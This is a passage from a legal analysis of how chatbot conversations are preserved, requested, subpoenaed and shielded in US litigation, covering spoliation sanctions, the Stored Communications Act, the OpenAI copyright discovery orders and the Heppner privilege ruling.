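Delaware's Court of Chancery has its own Rule 37(e), which is similar to the federal rule but lets a judge presume the lost evidence was unfavourable, or even enter judgment, if the party acted recklessly. Recklessness here means being aware that doing something, or failing to do it, may destroy evidence. An executive who knows about a litigation hold and ignores it can be reckless without meaning to hide anything.

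The leading example of a failure to preserve messages is *Goldstein v. Denner* (2024), a shareholder suit against the investor Alexander Denner in the Delaware Court of Chancery. Business Law Today's *Litigation Risks in Delaware for Failing to Preserve Messaging Data* recounts that Denner lost his texts when he upgraded his phone. One colleague's phone had allegedly fallen into a swimming pool, and another's deleted texts after 30 days. None of the three had a backup. The court imposed sanctions. Denner and a colleague swore that they had not been reckless, but the court explained the following month that they had received three litigation holds and done nothing to save their texts. Denner's lawyers had also told him to speak to them before replacing his phone. The court drew two inferences against the defendants but refused to bar them from presenting evidence.

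The WWE executives went further. They used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. After receiving holds that specifically mentioned instant messages, McMahon and three others changed the settings on individual chats, in some cases to delete messages after an hour. Another executive never checked his settings. Laster did not believe their claims that they were unfamiliar with settings they had changed so often, and found that they had been at least reckless.

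The shareholders could not say what the missing messages contained, but they only had to explain plausibly why the messages could have been relevant. The executives then had to show that the loss did no harm. The defendants pointed out that discovery had been extensive, with two companies alone producing more than 37,000 documents. Laster replied that nobody knew how many messages were missing and that people who delete selectively are likely to remove the most revealing ones.

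He then presumed five facts against the defendants, including that the promise of a continued role had influenced McMahon's decisions about the merger. The defendants can still try to disprove these facts at trial, but they need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual balance of probabilities. That standard is hard to meet when the best evidence of what someone was thinking may have been in the messages he deleted.

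Delaware judges also punish deliberate destruction of evidence. The Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog's *Chancery Imposes Penalties for Intentional Spoliation Coupled with Forgeries and Lies* (2026) describes a case in which parties deleted messages on a vast scale around the time they received discovery requests, and again when their opponents asked the court to enforce those requests. The court drew inferences against the parties who deleted the messages and made them pay legal fees.

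*From Signal to ChatGPT* (Stuhlmiller and Guarnera, 2026) treats disappearing messages and chatbot conversations as related risks for directors. The comparison seems sound, since the rule covers electronic information of any kind. If the engineer's manager left automatic deletion on after a hold that named ChatGPT, a federal judge would need evidence that the manager meant to deprive the engineer of the chats before presuming the lost chats were unfavorable. In Delaware state court, evidence that he knew about the setting and the hold might be enough.

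### A chat deleted on March 10

Suppose the manager consulted the chatbot on February 28, deleted the conversation on March 10 and fired the engineer on March 14. A letter from the engineer's lawyer arrives on March 20, and the court accepts that nobody could reasonably have foreseen a dispute before then. The provider purges deleted chats after 30 days, so it will delete its copy on April 9.

| Period | What may still exist | Who can save it |
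|---|---|---|
| March 10 to 19 | The provider's copy, any archive the employer keeps, and text the manager pasted into emails or documents | The manager or the company, but neither has a duty yet |
| March 20 to April 9 | The same copies | The company must act: its administrator can search the archive, and the manager or the company's lawyers can ask the provider to restore or hold the chat |
| After April 9 | The archive, pasted text and perhaps traces on the manager's computer | The company's technical staff or a forensic expert |

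On these dates, the manager did nothing wrong by deleting the chat, because Rule 37(e) does not apply to evidence lost before the duty to preserve begins. But the chat was still recoverable on March 20, and the company had 20 days to look for another copy and contact the provider.

If it does so on March 21 and the provider refuses to help, the company has probably taken reasonable steps and is not at fault. The provider is not at fault for following its normal schedule either, unless a court has ordered it to keep chats, as one did with OpenAI.

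If the hold notice mentions only emails and texts, and nobody asks the manager about chatbots until May, the engineer can argue that the company let the last copy disappear while it had a duty to save it. The company will reply that its inaction made no difference because the provider would have refused anyway. No court appears to have decided this exact point, and the result may depend on what the provider's support staff could restore. If the engineer wins and shows prejudice, she can expect measures to cure it. Without evidence of intent, though, a federal judge could not presume that the chat was damaging.

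Her lawyer can improve her position by naming chatbots in the letter of March 20. The company could then hardly claim it had not thought of them. A request for only "relevant documents" creates the same legal duty but leaves the company more room for excuses.

The lawyer will also dispute when the manager should have expected a lawsuit. The engineer had reported a safety fault, and the manager was already asking how to let her go without trouble. The deleted chat may have contained the best evidence of what he expected. If a judge decides that he should have expected a lawsuit by February 28, he deleted the chat while under a duty to keep it, and the next question is why he deleted it.

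### Asking for a limited set of chats

A party that asks a federal court to order production of chats must first show that they are relevant. A demand for someone's whole chatbot history tends to fail both the relevance and proportionality tests of Rule 26(b)(1).

OpenAI and Microsoft asked for the contents of every ChatExplorer log. They argued that the logs would show Times staff using AI for journalism, which would support their claim that copying the paper's articles was fair use. Wang answered that fair use depends on what the copier does with the work, not on what the owner later does with the copier's product. Nobody disputed that Times employees used the technology for other tasks, so the individual prompts would add nothing.

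Wang would have refused the request as disproportionate even if the logs had been relevant. The Times said its lawyers would have to check each of the more than 80,000 entries for confidential legal advice and journalists' sources. Wang calculated that this would take about 1,333 hours at one minute per entry. Two lawyers working 60 hours a week at $750 an hour would need 11 weeks and cost over $1 million. This review was the main cost, though the defendants had called the burden minimal because the logs would fit into a spreadsheet of less than two gigabytes.

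The engineer can make a much stronger request. Tyson & Mendes' *From Novelty to Evidence* advises lawyers to find out first whether the other party used a chatbot, and then to limit the request by topic, dates and platform. Hers might ask for:

- conversations between January 14 and March 20 in which the manager discussed the engineer, her safety report, her performance or her dismissal;
- from any ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot account he used for work, including personal ones;
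- as an export with uploaded files and message times, not as screenshots.

The request starts in January because she reported the fault in mid-February, and the earlier weeks may show whether he was already unhappy with her work. The answer might help the company, but including those weeks makes the request look less like a search for embarrassing remarks.

Tyson & Mendes also suggests having the other party prompt the chatbot to search its own history and write an audit report. That might help find a forgotten conversation, but it should not replace the export. The chatbot may not have access to older chats, and it can leave things out or make them up, even though the suggested prompt tells it not to invent anything.

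The lawyer should also serve the request formally and on time. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert’s AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) describes a Connecticut case in which a magistrate judge ordered a plaintiff to hand over the prompts its expert had used to analyse documents. The plaintiff objected that the prompts did not exist, that nobody had served a formal request for them and that the motion was late. The district court put the order on hold while it considered the objection.

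### Deposition questions and the privilege log

In a deposition, a witness answers the lawyers' questions under oath before trial. The engineer's lawyer could ask the manager which chatbots he used, whether he discussed the engineer with any of them, and whether he copied an answer into an email. The lawyer should ask separately what he deleted and when, whether automatic deletion was on, and what he did after receiving the hold notice. If he says nobody mentioned chatbots to him, the next questions should be about what the company did to preserve evidence.

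A user's answers can be checked against the provider's records. Harp's first written explanation to the Alabama judge did not mention ChatGPT. At the hearing he admitted using it for a general search, and later admitted that it could have produced the quotations. He said he had used the free version, but his emails from OpenAI showed that he had bought a subscription four days before filing the brief, and also showed the date he deleted the account. A request for chats should therefore cover the provider's messages about opening, paying for and closing the account.

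An admission that someone used a chatbot does not entitle the other side to every record of that use. According to Fisher Phillips' *Can Your AI Chat History Be Used Against You in a Lawsuit?*, an employee suing without a lawyer admitted in a deposition that ChatGPT had helped her draft court papers. The company then demanded "all documents and information" about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. The Employer Handbook's *The Civil Case That Brings Some Sanity to the AI Privilege Debate* reports that the judge refused the demand, partly because the company had missed the discovery deadline and partly because it was trying to learn how she had analysed her own case.

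A party that withholds relevant chats as privileged must list them in a privilege log. An entry might give the date, the account, who wrote the prompts, whether a lawyer had asked for the work, the general subject and the protection claimed. An entry such as "ChatGPT conversation, legal" has too little detail for the other side to challenge the claim, but quoting the prompt would reveal what the party wants to protect. If there are hundreds of conversations, the parties can agree to log them by category or to use the dates and titles from the export. Sidley notes a New York ruling that required a log of communications metadata, which is much quicker to prepare than a written description of each communication.

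A party may also have to identify what it uploaded to the chatbot. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) describes a case where the judge protected a plaintiff's prompts but ordered the plaintiff to disclose all the discovery material it had shared with ChatGPT, including anything covered by the protective order. ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn’t Written for ChatGPT* calls this an inventory obligation that most lawyers have not budgeted for. A party can compile the inventory from the files in a full export, but may have to rely on memory if it kept only screenshots.

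## Obtaining chats from the AI company

If the engineer's manager has deleted his chats, OpenAI may have the only remaining copy. The engineer is unlikely to get it. OpenAI is not a party to her lawsuit, so she would have to subpoena the company, and the Stored Communications Act probably bars it from disclosing what the manager typed. Police investigating a crime could get the same chats with a warrant. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI, obtained 20 million conversations through ordinary discovery, nearly all from people with no connection to the case.

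### What the Stored Communications Act forbids

When Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, a Senate committee worried that the Constitution might not protect data held on another company's computers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). The Act applies to two kinds of business, and one company can be both. An electronic communication service lets its users "send or receive wire or electronic communications", as an email company does. A remote computing service offers the public computer storage or processing, as a cloud storage company does.

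Section 2702 of the Act, reprinted in Combs Waterkotte's *Chapter 121*, forbids a company that offers either service to the public from knowingly divulging the contents of stored communications to "any person or entity". The engineer's employer does not offer its own archive of staff chats as a service to the public, so it cannot use the Act as a reason to withhold the archive.

Exceptions allow a provider to disclose contents with the user's consent, to the person a message was meant for, or to police who have a warrant. A provider may also volunteer them to the authorities in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, which could cover a tip-off like the one OpenAI gave the FBI in the Florida threats case. But there is no exception for civil discovery. Colorado Lawyer lists decisions to that effect in cases involving AOL, YouTube and Facebook.

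In the YouTube case, Viacom had sued YouTube for copyright infringement, and in 2008 a federal judge in New York refused to make YouTube hand over users' private videos. The decision is especially relevant to chatbots because it shows that the Act, where it applies, can protect users even when their provider is a party to the lawsuit.

The Act protects records that do not reveal contents, such as the account holder's name and the dates of use, much less. Providers may give these records to private litigants. A subpoena to OpenAI might therefore help the engineer prove that the manager had an account and used it on February 28, but not what he asked.

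### Whether the Act covers a chatbot

When Colorado Lawyer's article appeared in mid-2026, no reported decision had settled whether a conversation with a chatbot is a protected communication. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that it clearly is. She points out that for more than 20 years, courts have treated data passing between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though only a computer is at the other end. They have also treated search queries and information typed into online forms as the contents of communications. A prompt is much like either, and the chatbot's reply reveals the substance of the exchange just as directly.

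*Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from the Act's legislative history. In the passage Pfefferkorn quotes, Pell and Salgado argue that a communication doesn't need a second person, so a prompt sent to an AI service for processing qualifies. *Colorado Lawyer* adds that a chatbot's history feature is a form of storage. It also relies on a lawsuit over Google's handling of search queries, but that case settled, so it is weak authority.

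These arguments are stronger on whether prompts are "contents" than on whether OpenAI is the kind of company the Act restrains. An email company carries messages between other people, whereas a prompt goes only to OpenAI's own system. In 2005 a federal court in New York held that the airline JetBlue did not become either kind of provider merely because customers sent it information through its website. A litigant could argue that ChatGPT is closer to JetBlue's booking page than to Gmail. If OpenAI is the intended recipient of a prompt, it might itself be able to consent to disclosure, because the Act accepts consent from either the sender or the recipient.

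OpenAI could answer that it is at least a remote computing service, since users send it text to process and it stores the results for them. But the Act protects material held by such a service only if the provider keeps it solely to provide storage or processing and is not authorised to access the contents for other purposes. The provider is allowed to train its models on chats from many consumer accounts, which looks like another purpose.

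A California appeals court took a similar view of social media messages in July 2024, in a case involving Snap, the company behind Snapchat. *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court* (Pell and Salgado, 2024) criticised the ruling for upsetting decades of settled understanding. The case went to the state's supreme court, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that businesses should not lose the Act's protection just because they can access messages for their own legitimate purposes. The Chamber's *Snap Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County* (2025) still listed the case as pending in July 2026.

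If courts apply the appeals court's reasoning to chatbots, whether the Act covers a chat could depend on the terms of the account. A business contract that bars the provider from training on chats would help keep them within the Act, while chats from the manager's free personal account might fall outside it. The consequences would extend beyond civil lawsuits because the same definitions of a provider shape foreign intelligence surveillance and international agreements on police access to data, as Pervaiz (2026) notes in *The Stored Communications Act at 40*.

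The panel of privacy lawyers described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* seems about right in thinking that the Act probably covers many chatbots, but that its outdated definitions could lead a court to decide otherwise.

### A subpoena to a company outside the case

In *Assini v Hayward*, a New York state case, Alpha Tech Lending's founder and other plaintiffs sued the company's former president, John Recchio, over a competing venture. Recchio had no lawyer and used ChatGPT to prepare his court papers. They subpoenaed OpenAI for the prompts, uploads and answers behind those papers, and for any chats that mentioned the plaintiffs, their company or the lawsuit.

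Recchio asked the court to block the subpoena, and Fischer (2026) did so on June 4 in *Assini v Hayward*. She treated the chats as material Recchio had prepared for litigation and did not mention the Stored Communications Act. Her decision is therefore little help to someone whose chats had nothing to do with preparing a lawsuit, such as the engineer's manager. She also left open the possibility of a later order requiring OpenAI to produce records. The plaintiffs' lawyer said they would appeal, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026).

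Recchio could object because he was a party and knew about the subpoena. The engineer's manager might not have that chance. If the engineer sues only the company, the federal rules require her to notify the company, but not the manager, before she serves OpenAI with a subpoena for documents. He would depend on his employer or OpenAI to tell him.

Her best route is still through the user. Colorado Lawyer describes a case in which the city of Detroit argued that the Act protected text messages held by its pager company. The court held that the Act did not excuse the city from its own discovery obligations, and ordered it to authorise the messages' release. In another case, a federal court in Kansas compelled a litigant to consent to the release of his stored emails. A judge could make a similar order for a ChatGPT account. It would be most useful soon after a chat is deleted, when the user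 can no longer export it but OpenAI may still have it.

### Warrants and other government demands

Criminal investigators can obtain chats more easily, because the Act expressly allows the government to demand contents. Section 2703 sets the procedure, which ranges from a subpoena to a warrant depending on the information sought. To issue a warrant, a judge must find probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime.

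The warrant requirement has old gaps, however. Pell and Salgado point out that, on some readings, the government needs no warrant for material more than 180 days old or for anything the user has already opened. People normally read a chatbot's answer as soon as it appears, so the second gap could apply to almost every chat. Pell and Salgado propose a single warrant rule for all content, with notice to users and a way to exclude evidence obtained in breach of the rules. The Act currently provides no way to exclude such evidence and does not require investigators with a warrant to notify the user.

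The Fourth Amendment may protect chats that statutes do not. It generally requires a warrant for a search, but under the "third-party doctrine" people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in 1976. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court declined to apply it to months of phone location records, partly because people do not really choose to share them.

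The court went further on June 29, 2026, when it held by 6 to 3 in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a search when they use a "geofence" warrant, which demands data on phones near a particular place at a particular time. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) notes that the majority reached this result despite the third-party doctrine. The case involved only a few hours of location data, according to UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026).

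*Chatrie* makes constitutional protection for chats more likely but does not settle the question. A few months earlier, the Perkins Coie panel had argued that chats deserve at least as much protection as location data, because they record people's private thoughts about illness, belief and relationships. The government can reply that a phone reports its location mostly automatically, while a user chooses every word of a prompt. The panel also warned that a court might find less privacy where a service passes chats to plug-ins and other companies' software. Constitutional protection would not help the manager against the engineer, because the Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not private litigants.

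In practice, federal investigators already seem to be getting warrants. OpenAI's policy is to disclose user content only in response to "a valid warrant or equivalent". xAI, which makes Grok, has a vaguer policy that also mentions subpoenas, though the FBI used a warrant to obtain one suspect's Grok prompts.

The 80-odd accounts in OpenAI's figures for late 2025 are still very few for a company whose weekly users, according to Pfefferkorn, make up more than a tenth of the world's population. But a company's count leaves out chats that police read on a suspect's phone. The Congressional Research Service describes a vandalism suspect who gave officers his passcode and consent, and whose ChatGPT history included questions about the consequences of smashing windshields.

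Investigators can also start with a chat and look for the person who wrote it. In September 2025, federal agents investigating child exploitation knew a suspect only by an online username. He had told an undercover agent about harmless exchanges with ChatGPT, including a question about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The agents obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the account used for those prompts.

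That warrant sought one person, but Pfefferkorn worries that a company able to find one account from a prompt could also list everyone who had typed something similar. Geofence warrants grew to more than a quarter of all US warrants Google received, until Google changed how it stored location data and could no longer comply. A warrant for everyone who asked about a particular poison would cover novelists and worried parents as well as any poisoner, and most of them would probably never learn that police had looked at their accounts.

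### The order to keep deleted chats

When the provider is a party, it has the same duties to preserve and produce evidence as any other party, but its evidence may consist of other people's conversations.

The Times and other news publishers allege that ChatGPT reproduces their articles. They wanted to examine its answers, but users kept deleting chats. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs it would otherwise delete. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025) explains that the order covered chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws required it to erase. OpenAI had to set the chats aside but did not have to give them to the Times.

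OpenAI told customers that the order exempted ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and business software customers with a zero data retention agreement. The order covered Free, Plus and Pro users, as well as ChatGPT Team, a plan for small businesses. A small company's deleted chats could therefore be kept even if it paid for a business account.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. She refused on May 16 but left the company free to ask again. According to Law360's *OpenAI*, she noted that the company had not said whether it had taken any steps to preserve the data or whether it could.

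On the same day, Jason Bramble, a ChatGPT user and president of the company Spark Innovations, asked to join the case solely to oppose the order. Another user, Aidan Hunt, also tried and failed to intervene. *Judge denies creating “mass surveillance program” harming all ChatGPT users*, an Ars Technica article, reports that Wang considered users' privacy rights a collateral issue in a copyright case. She rejected the suggestion that she was creating a surveillance programme, writing that "the judiciary is not a law enforcement agency." Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, replied that police and private litigants would soon be asking OpenAI for chat histories anyway.

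Wang convincingly describes what the order did, but her answer is a less satisfying reason for excluding Hunt. OpenAI shared his interest in ending the order, but it also had to defend itself and control its costs, and no one in the case represented only the users.

The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order on June 26. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they are using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If some do, the surviving chats would understate the infringement, even though most people surely delete chats for other reasons. Belanger's *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* (2025) reports that Stein also pointed to OpenAI's user agreement, which allowed the company to retain data for legal process.

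In October 2025 the court approved a negotiated change that ended OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats, though OpenAI still had to retain those it had already set aside. Some accounts, including Colorado Lawyer's in mid-2026, describe the original order as if it were still in force. The order does not cover a chat deleted today, but OpenAI may have a separately stored copy of one deleted in June 2025.

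### Twenty million conversations

The logs that OpenAI eventually produced came from a different set, a sample of consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample excluded temporary and deleted chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. The news publishers had first asked in 2024 for logs "related to" their content. OpenAI replied that it could not easily search for them, because it compresses old conversations and can then see little more than their dates. It would have to decompress billions of chats to find every mention of The New York Times.

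The two sides therefore negotiated over a sample. The publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, later asked the court for 120 million, and eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI began to de-identify them. OpenAI says it had always expected to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats. In October the publishers demanded the whole sample and accused OpenAI of going back on an agreement.

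Wang sided with the publishers in an order dated November 7, and on December 3 she refused to reconsider it. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) summarises her reasoning. Chats that reproduced articles were relevant to the publishers' claim, and other chats could still matter to OpenAI's defence of fair use, which allows some copying without permission, because they showed what else people used ChatGPT for. She accepted that users' privacy concerns were sincere but thought three safeguards met them: the sample was a tiny fraction of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order would limit who could see the chats.

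OpenAI (2025) objected to Stein that almost none of the sample had any particular connection to the case. It cited the publishers' own estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations did, which would be 200 to 1,200 chats in a sample of 20 million. OpenAI offered to find these with search terms and text matching. For the remaining conversations, the publishers would see only statistics about how people used the chatbot.

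A judge could reasonably have accepted this proposal, but it left OpenAI to do much of the searching in a case about its own conduct. Text matching is good at finding copied passages but may miss a close paraphrase. And if OpenAI planned to argue that most people used ChatGPT for harmless purposes, its opponents could fairly ask to check the conversations behind that argument.

OpenAI also complained of a double standard, because Wang had refused its request for the Times's internal ChatExplorer logs but was now ordering the release of strangers' private chats. The rulings are easier to reconcile than OpenAI suggested, because she had found the Times's logs irrelevant. But the complaint is hard to answer on one point, which is that she had also spared the Times the work of reviewing its logs for privileged or confidential material. She had assumed that review would take a minute per entry,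 and at that rate checking 20 million conversations would take about 333,000 hours. Nobody was going to do that, so the chats of users who had told ChatGPT about their own legal problems would not be checked for such material.

Stein affirmed Wang's orders on January 5, 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that they were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". District judges usually apply this deferential test when they review a magistrate judge's discovery order. It allowed Stein to affirm the orders even if he would have ruled differently himself.

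OpenAI's privacy argument relied on an appeals court decision about wiretapped phone calls in an insider trading case. According to National Law Review, Stein rejected the comparison because ChatGPT users, unlike people whose calls were tapped, "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. The distinction is real but limited, because people who choose to use ChatGPT are not choosing to show their conversations to a newspaper's lawyers. *Chatrie*, decided six months later, shows that the Supreme Court does not always treat sharing data with a company as giving up privacy in it, although that case concerned the police and does not control civil discovery.

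OpenAI's position on consent has varied with the case. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company asked a court to dismiss a user's privacy suit, arguing that she had agreed to terms saying her prompts "may be disclosed to third parties". Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025), said that companies that cared about privacy would not collect so much data.

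OpenAI's December memorandum does not list the Stored Communications Act among its authorities. This is surprising because the YouTube decision, from the same federal district, had protected users' private videos from a copyright plaintiff. If the Act covers ChatGPT, OpenAI gave up what might have been its best argument. Stein's decision is therefore weak authority against a provider that does raise the Act.

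*News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026) reports that the publishers were already asking for deleted chats as well. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

In July the publishers asked for sanctions. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused OpenAI of deleting logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's answers for their work. If the accusation about search tools is true, it undermines the explanation that led both sides to accept a sample, and millions of users' chats may never have needed to leave OpenAI.

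### What de-identification leaves in

OpenAI's process removes names, contact details and identifying numbers. OpenAI told the court in sworn statements that the process was not designed to remove private information that does not identify anyone, such as details of a person's finances or immigration status.

A set of such details can still point to one person. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million search queries with numbers in place of users' names. Reporters from The New York Times traced one number to a 62-year-old woman in Georgia, partly because she had searched for services in her town and for people with her surname. Paul Ohm's *Broken Promises of Privacy*, a 2010 article that OpenAI cites, is about such failures of anonymization.

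Chats are probably easier to trace than searches because people explain their circumstances in them. The manager might tell ChatGPT that an engineer at a small pump factory has reported a faulty valve, and that her husband works in the accounts department. Even if software removed every name, her colleagues would still know who she was. She never used the chatbot, so she would have had even less chance to object than the manager did.

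The danger is smaller in the copyright case than it was with AOL, because OpenAI did not publish the logs. Lawyers and experts who receive them are bound by the protective order and have little reason to hunt for individual users. But on December 4 Wang directed that the authors suing in a parallel class action also receive the sample, and each additional recipient adds some risk of a leak or a careless search. A court could reduce that risk by keeping the logs on a secure computer, recording every search and forbidding attempts to identify users, though it could not make the conversations anonymous in any strong sense.

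De-identification also limits what the logs can prove. The publishers can still count how often ChatGPT repeats an article, but the engineer could not find her manager in the logs even if she had access to them.

### The Tumbler Ridge ruling

OpenAI did invoke the Stored Communications Act in a later case, with little success. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then committed suicide. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 without alerting the police, and the shooter had opened another. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI in California for negligence.

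By late 2026 the plaintiffs had the chat logs, and the logs were in the court's file. OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, who has called for a legal privilege for conversations with AI, asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to keep them sealed from the public. She refused on December 3. US courts presume that their records are open, and anyone who wants documents like these sealed must give specific, compelling reasons.

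The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Corley found the request for "blanket" sealing particularly inappropriate because the media had already published much of the material. OpenAI cited the police investigation, but the police had not asked for secrecy. OpenAI also cited British Columbia's privacy law, but only vaguely, and the province opposed sealing.

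Corley also found that OpenAI, which had the burden of persuading her, had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT. That is narrower than a ruling that the Act does not apply. Another provider could make a fuller argument, perhaps drawing on the work of Pfefferkorn or of Pell and Salgado, and a different judge could accept it. The ruling does not bind other courts, but the engineer's lawyer would certainly quote it if OpenAI relied on the Act to resist her subpoena.

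Corley's ruling does not establish that companies can disclose users' chats "in their sole discretion," although *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026) interprets the case that way. If a court later decides that the Act covers ChatGPT, OpenAI will need the user's consent or another exception before it discloses anything.

The shooter could not object to publication. Corley noted that the sealing requests had been pending for more than a month and that no person or organisation in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. That may have been a lot to expect of relatives or classmates mentioned in the chats, who would have had to learn that they were in the logs, find out about a dispute in a Californian court and probably hire a lawyer there.

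Corley allowed narrow redactions. She declined the plaintiffs' request to remove possible sexual content involving a minor because ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems are central to the lawsuits. She withheld the conversations about weapons and explosives and gave the parties 14 days to meet about a narrow proposal for sealing them. She ordered the release of the remaining logs on December 8. In a post that day, Lee still described the release as scheduled.

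## Claiming attorney-client privilege for a chat

When the engineer asks the company for her manager's chats, its lawyers may claim that the chats are privileged. Attorney-client privilege would protect the chats best, because she could not overcome it by showing that she needs them, as she might with work product. But this privilege is hard to claim for a chat. Only one court appears to have ruled squarely on such a claim. In *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), a criminal case, the federal district court in Manhattan rejected it. The result was probably right on the facts, but parts of the reasoning are open to doubt, especially how the judge used the provider's privacy policy.

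### Thirty-one documents

Bradley Heppner was an executive of several companies, including the publicly traded GWG Holdings. Prosecutors allege that he defrauded GWG's investors of more than $150 million, partly by steering GWG into undisclosed deals with private companies he controlled. In 2025 he received a grand jury subpoena, and his lawyers' discussions with the government made clear that he was the target. He then consulted Claude. According to his lawyer, he "prepared reports that outlined defense strategy" and set out what he might argue about the facts and the law if prosecutors charged him.

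They did so that October. When FBI agents arrested him in early November, they also searched his home under a warrant and took documents and electronic devices. His lawyers told the government that about 31 of the documents recorded his exchanges with Claude, and listed them in a privilege log. The prosecutors agreed to set them aside unread until the court ruled.

The defence gave three reasons for withholding the documents. Heppner had typed in things he had learned from his lawyers, he had created the documents to talk to his lawyers, and he had later shared the contents with them. But the lawyers conceded that they "did not direct" him to use Claude, and that concession weakened almost every part of the claim.

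Judge Jed Rakoff ruled for the government from the bench on February 10, 2026 and explained why in a memorandum a week later. He wrote that the privilege covers communications that are between a client and a lawyer, that the client intends to keep confidential and does, and that are made to obtain or provide legal advice. Heppner's documents lacked "at least two, if not all three" of these elements. Rakoff also denied them work-product protection, because Heppner had prepared them without his lawyers' direction and they did not disclose the lawyers' strategy.

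### A chatbot is not a lawyer

Rakoff considered the first element enough to decide the claim. Claude is not a lawyer, Heppner did not argue that it was, and attorney-client privilege does not protect a discussion of a legal problem between two non-lawyers.

Some critics argue that Claude was not a party to any discussion, just as Google is not a party when a client types notes for a lawyer in Google Docs. Elizabeth Guo made this argument on the Harvard Law Review Blog in March 2026, citing cases in which the privilege covered clients' notes in Google Docs and Google Slides. Rakoff had already responded to the comparison with word processors, saying that using one is not privileged in itself and that every recognised privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship", a phrase he took from an article by Ira Robbins. That doesn't fully answer the argument, because the client in Guo's cases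 does have such a relationship with the lawyer who will read the notes.

A better reason to distinguish a chatbot from Google Docs is that a chatbot replies. The law professors Roth and Wexler, in their September 2026 essay *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, think *Heppner* was wrongly reasoned but still reject the comparison with a notepad. People use a chatbot, much like a consultant, to gain expertise they lack. Treating it as a notepad would extend the privilege to any legal question that a client typed in confidence, including questions that did nothing to help the lawyer. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling on similar grounds. Some prompts do look like notes, though. A client might paste in two pages of recollections and ask the chatbot only to put them in date order, and a judge could reasonably treat that differently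 from a request for a defence strategy.

Roth and Wexler instead object that the privilege already covers some conversations with non-lawyers. The leading case is *United States v. Kovel* (1961), from the federal appeals court for New York. An accountant employed by a law firm had refused to tell a grand jury what a client had told him. The court compared him to an interpreter, without whom some clients could not talk to their lawyers. The privilege can extend to a helper who is "necessary, or at least highly useful" for the client's consultation with the lawyer. It does not apply if the client wants the accountant's own advice.

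Roth and Wexler point out that the *Kovel* court saw no significant difference between an interpreter to whom the lawyer sends the client and one "brought along by the client", although many commentators assume that the lawyer must choose the helper. In a later case, the privilege covered notes that a client wrote in Farsi to prepare for talking to his lawyer, even though his son-in-law interpreted when they discussed them. In 2020 the New York appeals court applied the privilege to communications that included a consulting firm the client had hired, because the firm was essential for interpreting large quantities of data.

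On this view, Judge Rakoff should not have rejected the privilege claim solely because Claude is not a lawyer. He should also have asked whether Heppner needed Claude to get help from his lawyers. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) imagine a defendant who uses an AI translator. They think that defendant would lose the privilege under the ruling, which is hard to defend because a defendant who used a human interpreter would keep it.

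Most chats would probably fail the test for extending privilege to communications with an outsider. The Second Circuit held in 1999 that privilege doesn't apply just because the outsider "significantly assisted" the lawyer. The First Circuit requires the outsider to be "nearly indispensable" or to serve some specialised purpose, not merely to be convenient. Heppner spoke the same language as his lawyers and could have written to them without a chatbot. Roth and Wexler accept that he might have lost under their test too.

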